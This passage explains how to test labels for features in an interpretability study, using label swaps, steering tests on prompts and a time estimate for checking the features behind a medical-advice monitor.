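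A label can be tested by swapping it for another and comparing the scores. Swapping in labels from random other features, as in Chen's test, shows how much the score depends on the label at all. Swapping in a closely related label is a stricter test. For example, if a feature is labeled "medical advice" and the scorer does just as well with "medicine", the score doesn't support including "advice" in the label.

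The output test should use prompts on which the rival labels predict different answers. If the feature represents advice, removing it when a user asks about a sprained ankle should reduce the recommendations but leave the medical facts. If it represents medical vocabulary, the technical terms should disappear first. The 2,000 answers come from 20 prompts, five strengths and ten random seeds, with each combination run once with the feature and once with a random direction for comparison. A language model can rate the answers, but a person should read a sample to check that the text still makes sense.

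Researchers who change a label need to test it on new inputs, because they chose the new wording to fit the old ones. If the feature misses cases that other features catch, they can test those features together. If the feature responds to several unrelated things, they can list them in the label. If no wording works, a number or an invented word is safer than a familiar word that doesn't fit.

In this example, an accurate label doesn't give the company what it wanted, because a feature that fires on medical vocabulary will flag every encyclopedia article about ibuprofen and miss the grandmother's advice. The company would probably do better to train a classifier on examples of medical advice and test it on the same passages.

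The whole procedure takes about 13 hours per feature. One person would need roughly seven weeks to test a monitor that uses 20 features, and more than a hundred years to test all 16,384 features in the DECODE study, so researchers have to decide before they start which labels they intend to rely on.
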